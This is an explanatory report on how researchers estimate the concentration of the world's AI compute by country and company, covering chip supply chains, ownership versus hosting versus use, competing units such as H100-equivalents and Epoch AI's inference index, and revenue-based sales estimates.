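# Measuring how concentrated the world's AI compute is by country and company

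## What AI compute is and what it means to hold it

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is the far shorter one the model does each time somebody uses it. The same chips can do both. A company with more of them can train larger models and serve more customers, so governments and rival companies want to know who has how much.

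Nobody publishes figures for how much AI compute each country or company has. Researchers estimate it from company accounts, customs records, electricity capacity and satellite photographs. Their estimates differ partly because of ordinary error, but a good deal of the difference comes from what they count as "having" compute. The company that owns a chip, the country where it is located and the organisation that uses it are often three different parties.

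### From the chip to the cloud

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which spend most of their running time multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. An AI chip is a processor built to do that fast. For processors missing from the standard list, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses four criteria: circuits dedicated to matrix multiplication, memory fast enough to keep those circuits busy, support for 16-bit or 8-bit number formats (less precise but faster), and use in training a notable model. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, originally made for video games) are the most common AI chips. Others include Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and the Chinese company Huawei's Ascend. Laptop processors and most of the older equipment in data centres don't qualify, so a country's share of all data-centre capacity is a poor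 guide to its share of AI compute.

A manufacturer mounts AI chips on boards with ordinary processors and network ports to make a server, and stacks servers into racks. One common Nvidia rack, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 chips. A cluster is many racks joined by fast networking so that all the chips can work on one job. Colossus, a cluster that the developer xAI built in Tennessee, had 200,000 chips in March 2025, when it was the largest that Pilz and colleagues knew of. Its hardware cost about $7 billion and needed some 300 megawatts. Clusters are housed in data centres, buildings or campuses that supply electricity and cooling. Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the public estimates, reckons that an AI data centre draws roughly twice the power of the chips inside it.

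In a cloud business, a company runs computers in data centres and rents out the computing to others, who reach it over a network. The largest operators are called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists the US hyperscalers as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together own most of the world's AI compute. Of the five, only Meta had no cloud business when Epoch AI drew up the list. Neoclouds are newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The largest, CoreWeave, had about 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity around the end of 2025, and there are dozens of others.

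The tenants that attract the most attention are the frontier developers, the companies or divisions that build the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (called xAI before SpaceX bought it). OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. SpaceX, by contrast, rents out some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

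### One batch of chips

In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia. The batch, worth about $2.5 billion, is a useful example because accounts such as w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) identify nearly every party to the deal.

Nvidia designs the chips but has no factory of its own. According to NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), foundries such as TSMC of Taiwan produce its silicon wafers, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the product. Another company, Aivres, builds the chips into servers. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, buys the servers and installs them in Malaysian data centres, where ByteDance uses them for AI research. An honest list of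 compute holders could enter the batch under any of these names:

| Stage | Who "has" the chips | What a count at this stage records |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, United States | Sales by chip designer |
| Manufacture | TSMC, Taiwan | Output by chip factory |
| Server assembly | Aivres | Purchases by server maker |
| Purchase | Aolani Cloud, Southeast Asia | Ownership by company |
| Installation | Malaysia | Compute by host country |
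| Use | ByteDance, China | Compute by user |

Server assembly makes it hard to tell from Nvidia's revenue who holds its chips, because Nvidia often books sales at that stage. Customers with headquarters in Taiwan brought Nvidia $42.3 billion in the financial year to January 2026, about a fifth of its revenue, but Taiwan does not have a fifth of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia attributes 76 per cent of the data-centre part of that money to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia also reports that one direct customer supplied 22 per cent of its revenue and another 14 per cent. Direct customers include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies, so neither figure shows that any single company kept that share of the chips.

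Press reports need similar care. The w.media account of ByteDance's deployment in Malaysia describes 500 GPUs comprising 36,000 chips, which cannot be right, since each B200 chip is a GPU. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) describes 500 systems. Dividing 36,000 by 500 gives 72, the number of chips in an NVL72 rack, so the order was almost certainly for 500 racks at about $5 million each. A researcher who took "500 GPUs" literally would undercount the chips by a factor of 72. Most of the order was also still only planned. An Aolani spokesperson said the hardware the company was then operating was worth about $100 million, which is 4 per cent of the order's value.

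### Owner, host and user

Most estimates credit chips to their owner (the company they belong to), their host (the country where they are located) or their user (the organisation whose work runs on them). All three can differ, as Oracle's operations in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, may show. In *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball (2025) judged ByteDance to be Oracle's largest GPU customer and the likely tenant of most of its capacity in Southeast Asia. Their judgement rests partly on a widely held industry belief, which is weaker evidence than a contract. If they are right, a count by owner credits those chips to an American company, a count by host to Malaysia, and a count by user to a Chinese company.

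US law helps to produce this pattern. Since October 2023, the United States has required a licence to export powerful chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. ByteDance therefore needs a licence to buy B200s through a Malaysian subsidiary. But US export controls generally permit Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, as Epoch AI notes in its work on chip smuggling. Some Chinese demand has therefore shifted from buying chips to renting them, which a count by owner does not capture.

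A tenant chooses what runs on the chips, but only until the contract ends. At Abilene in Texas, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, Oracle signed a 15-year lease with the site's developer, Crusoe, and OpenAI committed to taking all the computing under five-year contracts. When those contracts end, OpenAI must renew or leave, while Oracle still has ten years of rent to pay and a say in who the next tenant is. Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reports that Oracle also planned to lease data centres on the Indonesian island of Batam from DayOne, a regional operator whose largest customer is ByteDance.

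It can also be unclear who owns the chips. Some data centres belong partly to joint ventures or special-purpose companies with outside investors, as Meta's planned Hyperion site will. Microsoft rents some compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers. Epoch AI assigns chips to owners informally, without strict legal or financial tests, and credits rented compute to the cloud company, not the customer. That seems a sensible rule for measuring who controls the stock, but it means Google's total is much larger than what Google DeepMind can use, since Google also uses compute for outside cloud customers, search and advertising.

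A data centre's host government has jurisdiction over it, but the operator's home government may also assert authority over the company. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how far such home-government claims might reach. It catalogues 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, some built and some planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent of the total by investment value, and 56 per cent of the value among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because they use investment value as a proxy for computing power, coverage of China is thin, and 53 per cent of the projects have no identified operator. Even so, given these figures, it is hard to treat a data centre as belonging to a country just because it was built there. Which government would prevail in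 a dispute depends on its power to enforce its claim and on whether the company cooperates.

### Who keeps the estimates

Epoch AI publishes the fullest set of public figures, with separate databases on chip sales, owners, users and individual large data centres. Its *Geopolitics of AI* page also lists a database, added in October 2026, that uses customs records to locate chips by country. Academic groups have made their own counts, including Pilz and colleagues' dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers. Analyst firms such as SemiAnalysis and Omdia have more detailed data but sell most of it, so outsiders rely on the part that becomes public.

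Official bodies also rely on Epoch AI's data. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, used it to chart countries' AI computing capacity and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Agreement between the chart and Epoch AI's estimates is therefore not independent confirmation of those estimates.

Companies rarely disclose how many chips they have, so none of this amounts to a census. Epoch AI cites Meta as an exception. In January 2024 Meta announced plans to buy about 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, but it never confirmed whether it had done so. Nvidia's accounts give revenue for broad groups of customers. Since early 2026 the company has divided its data-centre revenue into "Hyperscale" and "AI Clouds, Industrial & Enterprise" (Our World in Data, 2026), so individual buyers' shares have to be guessed. Frontier developers also disclose little,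 and Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) often works back from a developer's electricity capacity or spending. Counting machines one at a time misses even more. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their own list covers 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

Even at very large sites, the owner of the chips can be unknown. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a campus in Johor with 473 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, a capital cost of $17.9 billion and computing power equal to about 584,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI worked this out from satellite and drone pictures, the cooling equipment and company statements, but it does not know who owns the chips.

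### Why people want the figure

Competition authorities judge a market partly by the shares of its largest suppliers, and suppliers of AI compute often compete with their own customers. Google rents compute to Anthropic, while Google DeepMind's models compete with Anthropic's. A cloud company with a large enough share of the world's AI chips could deny a rival capacity or charge it more, but a rival with many other places to rent could switch to one of them.

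Estimates of China's AI compute are also needed to judge whether US export controls work, since Washington restricts chip sales in order to limit that compute. The US rule on sales to China raises a further question of whether those sales divert chips from American customers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, points out that the rule offers no method for deciding this. Chinese orders have taken up production capacity. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200 chips to meet them by early March 2026, then reportedly stopped to wait for Beijing's approval and switched capacity to a newer generation for US buyers.

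The most serious worry is that one company or government could use a dominant share of compute to entrench its power. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that once AI surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, a few people with exclusive access to it could seize power even in an established democracy. These systems would run on chips, so whoever held most of the world's compute could run more of them than everyone else combined.

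For each of these purposes, the size of the largest shares matters more than the world total. Ten companies that each hold a tenth of the chips pose a different problem from one company that holds nine tenths. Measuring concentration therefore means finding the largest share among the companies that design and make AI chips, among the companies that own them, among the countries that host them and among the organisations that use them.

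## Choosing the unit to count in

Any total of the world's AI compute combines chips that differ greatly. In 2024 Nvidia's H100 cost about $25,000, while one of Google's smaller TPUs, the v5e, cost about $2,700 and had a fifth of the H100's rated speed. Researchers can count chips by number, by rated operations per second, by electrical power, by money spent or by measured performance on real work. The choice can make a company's share several times larger or smaller.

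The table measures the chips sold in the third quarter of 2024 in four of these units. It uses the estimates behind Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* and leaves out Amazon's older chips, for which the dataset has no power or price figures. The shares have changed since 2024, but the table still shows how much they depend on the unit.

| Chip designer | Number of chips | Rated 8-bit speed | Rated chip power | Money spent |
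|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 53% | 63% | 62% | 80% |
| Google | 28% | 14% | 17% | 7% |
| AMD | 7% | 13% | 10% | 5% |
| Amazon | 6% | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Huawei | 6% | 3% | 5% | 6% |

Google made more than a quarter of the chips but received only 7 per cent of the spending. Nvidia comes first whichever unit is used, but a competition authority would treat a share of 53 per cent very differently from one of 80 per cent.

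### Chips, watts and dollars

The number of chips is the easiest figure to find, since companies announce it and newspapers repeat it, but it overstates the computing power of anyone with many weak chips. A commenter on the newsletter ChinaTalk compares Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips, with an Nvidia system of 72 B200s. Huawei's system has 5.3 times as many chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the rated power as 700 watts for the 910C and 1,000 watts for the B200, so Huawei's chips need about 3.7 times as much electricity in total. Yet the Huawei system's rated 16-bit speed is only about 1.9 times that of the Nvidia system.

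Chip counts also understate growth, because each generation is faster than the last. Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of those shipments doubled, and the third quarter's total of about 800,000 chips was equivalent to 2 million H100s.

Electrical power is a useful unit because outsiders can often estimate it even when the chips are secret. However, it overstates the computing capacity of old and inefficient hardware. Huawei's Ascend 910B draws 400 watts for about 0.35 of an H100's rated speed, or some 1,130 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100 itself. Power also understates growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* cites forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each expand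 their power capacity by 2.5 to 3 times in 2026, and projects that this would roughly quadruple their computing power. Researchers also have to consistently count either the chips' power or the whole data centre's.

Spending is the best documented of the five units because it appears in audited accounts, but it overstates the share of buyers who pay more for a given amount of computing. In the same sales data, one H100-equivalent cost about $25,000 when bought as an H100, about $6,000 as Amazon's Trainium2, and about $80,000 as an H20, the slowed-down chip that Nvidia made for China under US export controls. Counting by spending therefore exaggerates how much compute Chinese buyers received. It also understates how much Google and Amazon have, because they design their own chips and so avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin.

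Cost totals for a whole site include buildings and power equipment as well as chips. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and cost about $35 billion. That is $50,000 per H100-equivalent, and most of it can't be the price of the chips if they cost around $6,000.

### The H100-equivalent

Most public estimates use rated speed, expressed in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI defines the unit this way:

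H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The 8 bits are the precision of the arithmetic, meaning the number of binary digits used to store each value. Using fewer digits makes the arithmetic faster and fits more values into memory. The 8-bit format may be floating-point (FP8), which covers a wide range of sizes, or integer (INT8). If a chip has no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed instead. "Dense" means that the chip performs every multiplication. Manufacturers often advertise a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros. Mixing the two kinds of figure causes a factor-of-two error.

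An H100 performs about 989 trillion dense operations a second at 16 bits and about 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. Google's TPUv7 performs about 4,600 trillion at 8 bits, roughly 2.3 times as many as the H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

According to the ChinaTalk commenter, Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips, a current model, and performs 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is about 980 trillion per chip, or 0.49 H100e. One million of these chips would count as 490,000 H100e, and it takes nearly five 950DTs to equal one TPUv7. The 0.49 is provisional because a reader's comment is a weak source for a specification.

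The older Ascend 910C scores higher than the 950DT, at about 0.77 H100e in Epoch AI's sales data. Its 8-bit rating is for integer arithmetic, while the 950DT's is for floating-point, which is generally more useful for training. Both count equally in H100e. Multiplying Huawei's output by a single conversion factor would give a different total depending on which Ascend the factor was based on.

### How precision changes the ranking

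Eight bits is a compromise. A good deal of training still uses 16-bit arithmetic, and inference increasingly uses 4-bit.

Counting 16-bit operations instead of 8-bit ones would reverse the ranking of two older chips. AMD's MI250X performs 383 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 23 per cent more than the 312 trillion of Nvidia's A100. But only the A100 doubles its speed at 8 bits, so it scores 0.32 H100e to the MI250X's 0.19, a lead of more than 60 per cent.

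Nvidia's B200 and Google's TPUv7 are each worth 2.3 H100e when counted in 8-bit operations. The B200 performs 2,250 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, 4,500 trillion at 8 bits and, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, 9,000 trillion at 4 bits. Google publishes no rating for the TPUv7 below 8 bits. If researchers counted in 4-bit operations instead, and used 8-bit speed for chips without a lower mode, the B200 would be worth almost two TPUv7s.

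4-bit ratings would not necessarily be more accurate. The B300's 4-bit rating is 50 per cent higher than that of its predecessor, the B200, but its 16-bit rating is only 11 per cent higher. In a test of racks built with these two generations, SemiAnalysis measured 16,586 tokens (words or parts of words) a second per chip for the newer and 14,234 for the older, a gain of 17 per cent. The test covered one AI model at one speed setting, but in that case the 4-bit ratings would have greatly overstated the gain.

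### What rated speed leaves out

Rated speed is the rate at which a chip can calculate if the data are always ready, which they often aren't. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second from its memory while performing 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations, so it must perform about 600 operations per byte to stay busy. This is manageable in training, because the chip applies each of the model's stored values to thousands of tokens at once. In inference, a model produces its answer one token at a time, and each stored value (one byte at 8 bits) is used in only two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The chip would therefore have to serve about 300 requests together to stay busy. Each request also has its own cache, a store of results from the text the model has already processed, and the chip must read each cache separately.

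Inference therefore depends heavily on memory bandwidth (how fast data move between memory and the calculating circuits) and on memory size, which limits how many requests the chip can handle at once. The H100e measures neither. Epoch AI scores Nvidia's H200 the same as the H100 because they calculate at the same speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's usual 80, and reads it about 45 per cent faster.

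The speed of the links between chips also matters, since large models are spread over many chips that have to exchange results. Blablová and Rahman list a link speed of 1,800 gigabytes a second for the B200 and 540 for the Ascend 910C. But the 910C has about the same memory bandwidth as the H100 and more memory, so on paper the H100e understates its usefulness for inference.

Software, by contrast, favors Nvidia. CUDA, the programming system for Nvidia's chips, had been refined for more than fifteen years by 2025. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers often complain of crashes and poor documentation. Some Chinese companies have therefore kept their Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's Ascend chips for inference. Software can also change output a great deal on identical hardware. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* reports a gain of 2.7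 times from Nvidia's software improvements alone, which would not change the chips' rated performance.

Utilisation, the share of rated speed that a chip reaches in practice, also varies. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which the H100 achieved 70 to 75 per cent of its 16-bit rating on plain matrix multiplication. They also cite a finding by DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, that the 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance. They take this as 60 per cent of the H100's rating, which implies that the 910C reached about 80 per cent of its own rating. If DeepSeek was comparing the two chips' actual output, the 910C reached nearer 58 per cent. Either way, DeepSeek's 60 per cent is below the 0.77 at which the 910C is counted in H100e.

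Epoch AI describes its conversions as approximate and most accurate for training, where calculating speed is usually the limit. This mattered less when people mainly wanted to know who could train the next large model. As more of the world's chips go to running models, the unit suits a smaller share of their work.

### Measured performance

Another way to measure compute is to run real work on the chips and count the output. This captures the combined effect of memory, links and software, but the result depends on the test used.

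Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) contrasts two results that MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, published in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. With 1,536 requests running at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens a second, but each user received only about 32 a second, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, each user received 161 tokens a second, but total output was 804, lower by a factor of 61. Nexithon prefers to measure goodput, which counts only the requests that a system completes within set time limits. This excludes responses too slow for users to accept, but someone still has to choose the limits.

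A chip's output also depends on the equipment around it. Nexithon describes a test by WEKA, a storage company, and the neocloud Nebius on one server with eight Nvidia chips. Adding shared storage for the caches increased output per chip 3.7-fold because the server no longer had to recompute text it had already processed. WEKA has an interest in that result, but the mechanism is familiar. SemiAnalysis likewise describes agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task in many steps, as a systems problem.

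Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents and counts how many agents a system can support at an acceptable speed per megawatt it draws. This unit is practical for a company short of electricity but less so for a census, which would need comparable results for every chip in the world's stock, including old ones and Chinese ones that outsiders can't easily obtain.

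### The Inference Performance Index

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which is calculated from chip specifications, on 9 November 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a report for the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how it works. The index estimates how many requests a chip could serve at once on one fixed workload. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in its cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, much like a request from a coding agent late in a long job. The calculation accounts for memory size and bandwidth, data exchange between chips and support for low precision, as well as calculating speed. Epoch AI states the result in equivalents of the GB300, a version of the B300 that Nvidia sells in racks of 72.

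On this measure, a GB300 is worth about 25 H100s or eight H200s, although its rated 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times that of either. An H200 is therefore worth about three H100s, and since the two have the same rated speed, the difference comes entirely from memory. The links between chips also have a large effect. A GB300 in a rack that joins 72 chips has about 1.9 times the capacity of a similar chip in a server that joins eight.

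Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* applies the index to all the AI chips sold to date. It reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew by a factor of 4.6 between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while its 8-bit computing power grew by a factor of 2.6. The 90% confidence interval for the larger figure, 4.2 to 5.1, covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type were sold, but not the choice of workload, which probably matters more.

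A GB300 represents more compute than an H200, but how much more depends on the measure. Nvidia makes both chips, so differences between rival companies' software don't explain the variation.

| Measure | GB300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1 |
| Rated 8-bit speed | 2.5 |
| Inference Performance Index | 8 |
| Coding agents per chip, Artificial Analysis test | 41 |
| Coding agents per megawatt, same test | 24 |
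| Throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, SemiAnalysis test | up to 15 |
| Throughput per megawatt on Kimi K3, same test | up to 80 |

The two Artificial Analysis ratios come from scores in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. NVIDIA published the last two ratios, and a vendor's "up to" figures show the best case. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion stored values, is hard to fit on an eight-chip H200 server, so testing with it makes the H200 look especially poor.

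Compared with these results, the index seems to understate the advantage of new hardware, but it could also overstate it. When Epoch AI checked its model against Kimi K3, the GB300's real throughput was about half of what the model predicted, because the index doesn't account for how mature the software is or how efficiently a particular AI model runs. This wouldn't affect comparisons if every chip fell short by half, but if older chips come closer to their predicted output, the index overstates the advantage of new ones.

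### Whether the index changes who is ahead

The index raises the share of whoever has Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300). In mid-2026 these chips supplied about 73 per cent of the world's estimated capacity for agentic inference but only 50 per cent of its rated 8-bit computing power. Switching to the index therefore multiplies the share held in Blackwell chips by 1.46 on average (73 ÷ 50) and the share held in other chips by 0.54 (27 ÷ 50). A company with 10 per cent of the world's H100e would have nearly 15 per cent of the inference capacity if all its chips were Blackwell, but about 5 per cent if it had an average mix of other chips.

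Nvidia's lead among chip designers widens as a result. Its Blackwell chips alone supply a larger share of inference capacity than the "over 60 per cent" of computing power that Epoch AI attributed to all Nvidia chips at the start of 2026. Among chip owners, Google's share probably falls, because it relies heavily on its own TPUs. The TPUv7 supplies about 14 per cent of the world's inference capacity by the index, and Google also has older TPUs and some Nvidia chips. It is unclear whether these are enough to keep Google in first place, because Epoch AI still ranks owners in H100e.

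China's share is almost certainly smaller when measured in inference capacity than in compute sold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put its share of the AI compute sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent. Blackwell and the TPUv7 together account for 87 per cent of inference capacity, and all other chips, including Huawei's, make up the remaining 13 per cent. Unless Chinese companies own a lot of Blackwell chips, their share must be well under a tenth. Applying the average multiplier would reduce the 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. That may be somewhat too low, since Nvidia reduced the H20's calculating speed far more than its memory, and chips with more memory score higher on the index.

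SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) found that Google's TPUv7 delivered up to 50 per cent better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in tests. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, found that TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 matched or beat the GB300 on the cost of generating tokens. A company with a smaller share of today's inference capacity can therefore add more capacity for the same money than a company with a larger share.

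### Matching the unit to the question

H100e is the best default unit for comparing computing power between companies or countries. It covers almost every AI chip, anyone can check the arithmetic, and it works well for training, where a large lead in compute most directly produces a better model. The Inference Performance Index is better for comparing who could run the most AI agents or serve the most customers, provided that the workload resembles the one the index is based on.

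Power suits questions about how fast a company or country can expand, and it is often the only clue to the size of a secretive site. Money suits questions about how much control a supplier has over its market. Chip counts are useful mainly as source data, because customs records and export licences count physical chips, and a researcher should convert them to another unit before comparing countries or companies. Measured performance is the right unit for a buyer choosing between two systems for a known job.

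When the same holder ranks first under two units, as Nvidia does under all four in 2024, that ranking is fairly reliable even if the exact share isn't. When the rankings differ, a researcher should give both figures and name the kind of work each one describes.

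## Estimating the world total from chip sales

Calculating a company's share of the world's AI compute requires an estimate of the total. Only a handful of companies design AI chips in large numbers, and most of them publish accounts, so estimating how many chips they sold is much easier than finding where the chips went. The main public dataset of such estimates is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese designers Huawei and Cambricon.

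For a designer that sells on the open market, the calculation for each chip model in each quarter is:

H100e sold = AI chip revenue × the model's share of that revenue ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip

Revenue comes from company accounts, the split between models mostly from executives' remarks to investors, and the prices from press reports and analysts.

### One quarter of Nvidia sales

For example, Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $41.1 billion for the fiscal quarter that ended in July 2025 and $51.2 billion for the one that ended in October. Epoch AI assumes that sales are steady within each fiscal quarter, so its figure for July to September is about a third of the first amount plus two thirds of the second, or $47.8 billion.

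Some of that money paid for cables and switches. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Nvidia's "Compute" category brought in $111.0 billion of the $131.4 billion of data-centre revenue in the first nine months of that fiscal year, or 84.5 per cent. The same share of the quarter's revenue is $40.4 billion. Compute also includes a little software and cloud revenue, and Epoch AI assumes that hardware makes up 95 to 99 per cent of the category. Using the midpoint, 97 per cent, gives $39.2 billion for hardware.

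The table splits this sum between chip models in the proportions implied by Epoch AI's published data for the quarter, and uses prices from the same dataset.

| Chip | Revenue | Price per chip | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | $23.1 billion | $43,000 | 537,000 | 2.53 | 1,359,000 |
| B200 | $12.8 billion | $37,000 | 346,000 | 2.53 | 875,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $3.1 billion | $25,000 | 124,000 | 1 | 124,000 |
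| H20 | $0.2 billion | $12,000 | 17,000 | 0.15 | 3,000 |
| Total | $39.2 billion | | 1,024,000 | | 2,361,000 |

Epoch AI's own estimates for the quarter add up to 1.03 million chips and 2.37 million H100e. The close match confirms only the revenue steps, because the split comes from the same data. The B200 counts as 2.53 H100e here rather than 2.3 because the dataset assumes Nvidia sold it in GB200 systems, where each chip is rated about 10 per cent higher.

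Price is the hardest input to estimate. Nvidia sells most Blackwell chips in racks of 72, and analysts disagree about what a rack costs. SemiAnalysis puts a GB200 rack at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC has estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Part of the rack price goes to networking equipment, which Nvidia records separately, and to components from other companies. After allowing for these, Epoch AI uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per chip for the GB200 and suggests $38,000 to $49,000 for the GB300. At the GB300 prices, the $23.1 billion in the table would buy between 471,000 and 608,000 chips.

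### Random draws instead of single guesses

Epoch AI handles this uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the whole calculation many times, each time with a new random value for every uncertain input. One run might combine a high B300 price with a low share of revenue from software. Epoch AI publishes the median result as its estimate and the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as its 90% confidence interval. For B300s sold in July to September 2025, the median is 541,000 chips and the interval is 461,000 to 638,000. Most intervals in the dataset are wider, with an upper bound about twice the lower bound.

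Epoch AI draws its random values for prices from a log-normal distribution, so no price can be negative. A price is as likely to be above 1.5 times the median as it is to be below the median divided by 1.5.

Nvidia's own figures also provide a check on Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million Blackwell GPUs outside China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon, which Huang counted separately, so the 6 million GPUs were 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. It may be using Blackwell prices that are too high, or assigning too much revenue to Hopper. Switching to Nvidia's figures would add about 0.9 million H100e, or between 4 and 5 per cent of the world total at the end of 2025, which is quite a small error for an estimate built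 from revenue and press reports.

### Chips that never reach the open market

Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it acquires, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the AI chip revenue that Google's partner Broadcom reports every quarter. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. Its executives attributed roughly 65 per cent of this, or about $13 billion, to custom AI processors and the rest to networking. Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion of the processor revenue.

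The evidence for the 2024 estimate is slightly better. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board, so Meta had to disclose that it spent about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Subtracting this from Broadcom's custom-chip revenue leaves $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

Google's price per TPU is also secret, so Epoch AI adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and smaller parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

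price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 costs about $5,000 to make. Google would pay $10,000 for it if the seller's gross margin were 50 per cent, $12,500 at 60 per cent, and about $14,300 at 65 per cent. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, while outside estimates run from $8,000 to $13,000.

The split between TPU models can matter more to the estimate than the price. In January 2026, on expert advice, Epoch AI began assuming that Google switches production to new models faster than previously thought. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that this revision, along with lower assumed margins, raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5 per cent and their total computing power by 36 per cent. The newer v6e counts as 0.93 H100e, compared with 0.2 for the v5e it replaced.

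Broadcom's revenue is becoming a less precise guide to Google's purchases. In September 2026 Tan forecast AI semiconductor revenue of $21.7 billion for the next quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. According to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, Broadcom is also shipping more TPUs for Anthropic and more custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* notes that OpenAI's first chip has only just begun shipping. Researchers now have to divide a much larger sum among more customers.

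Epoch AI first estimated the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from data centres. It estimated that two large campuses built for Anthropic held about 1 million at the end of 2025, then scaled this up using rough guesses about how many of Anthropic's chips were elsewhere and how many Amazon used for other customers. This gave 2.5 million, and Epoch AI noted in its January 2026 data that it was relatively confident the true figure exceeded 2 million. On 5 February, Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", which could mean either delivered or running. Epoch AI cut its estimate to 1.4 million in March.

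That correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4 per cent of the world total but 44 per cent of Amazon's Trainium2 compute. Errors of this size hardly affect the world total, but they can greatly change a company's share. A confidence interval doesn't account for such errors unless the modeller thought to include them.

Epoch AI uses other shortcuts for the remaining designers. AMD's accounts combine its AI chips with ordinary server processors, so Epoch AI starts from AMD's statement that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts' estimates of output.

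### Checking the count against memory and packaging

Leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They also need advanced packaging to join the memory to the processor, and nearly all of them use a TSMC process called CoWoS for this. An estimate of chip sales must be too high if it requires more memory or packaging than these companies could supply.

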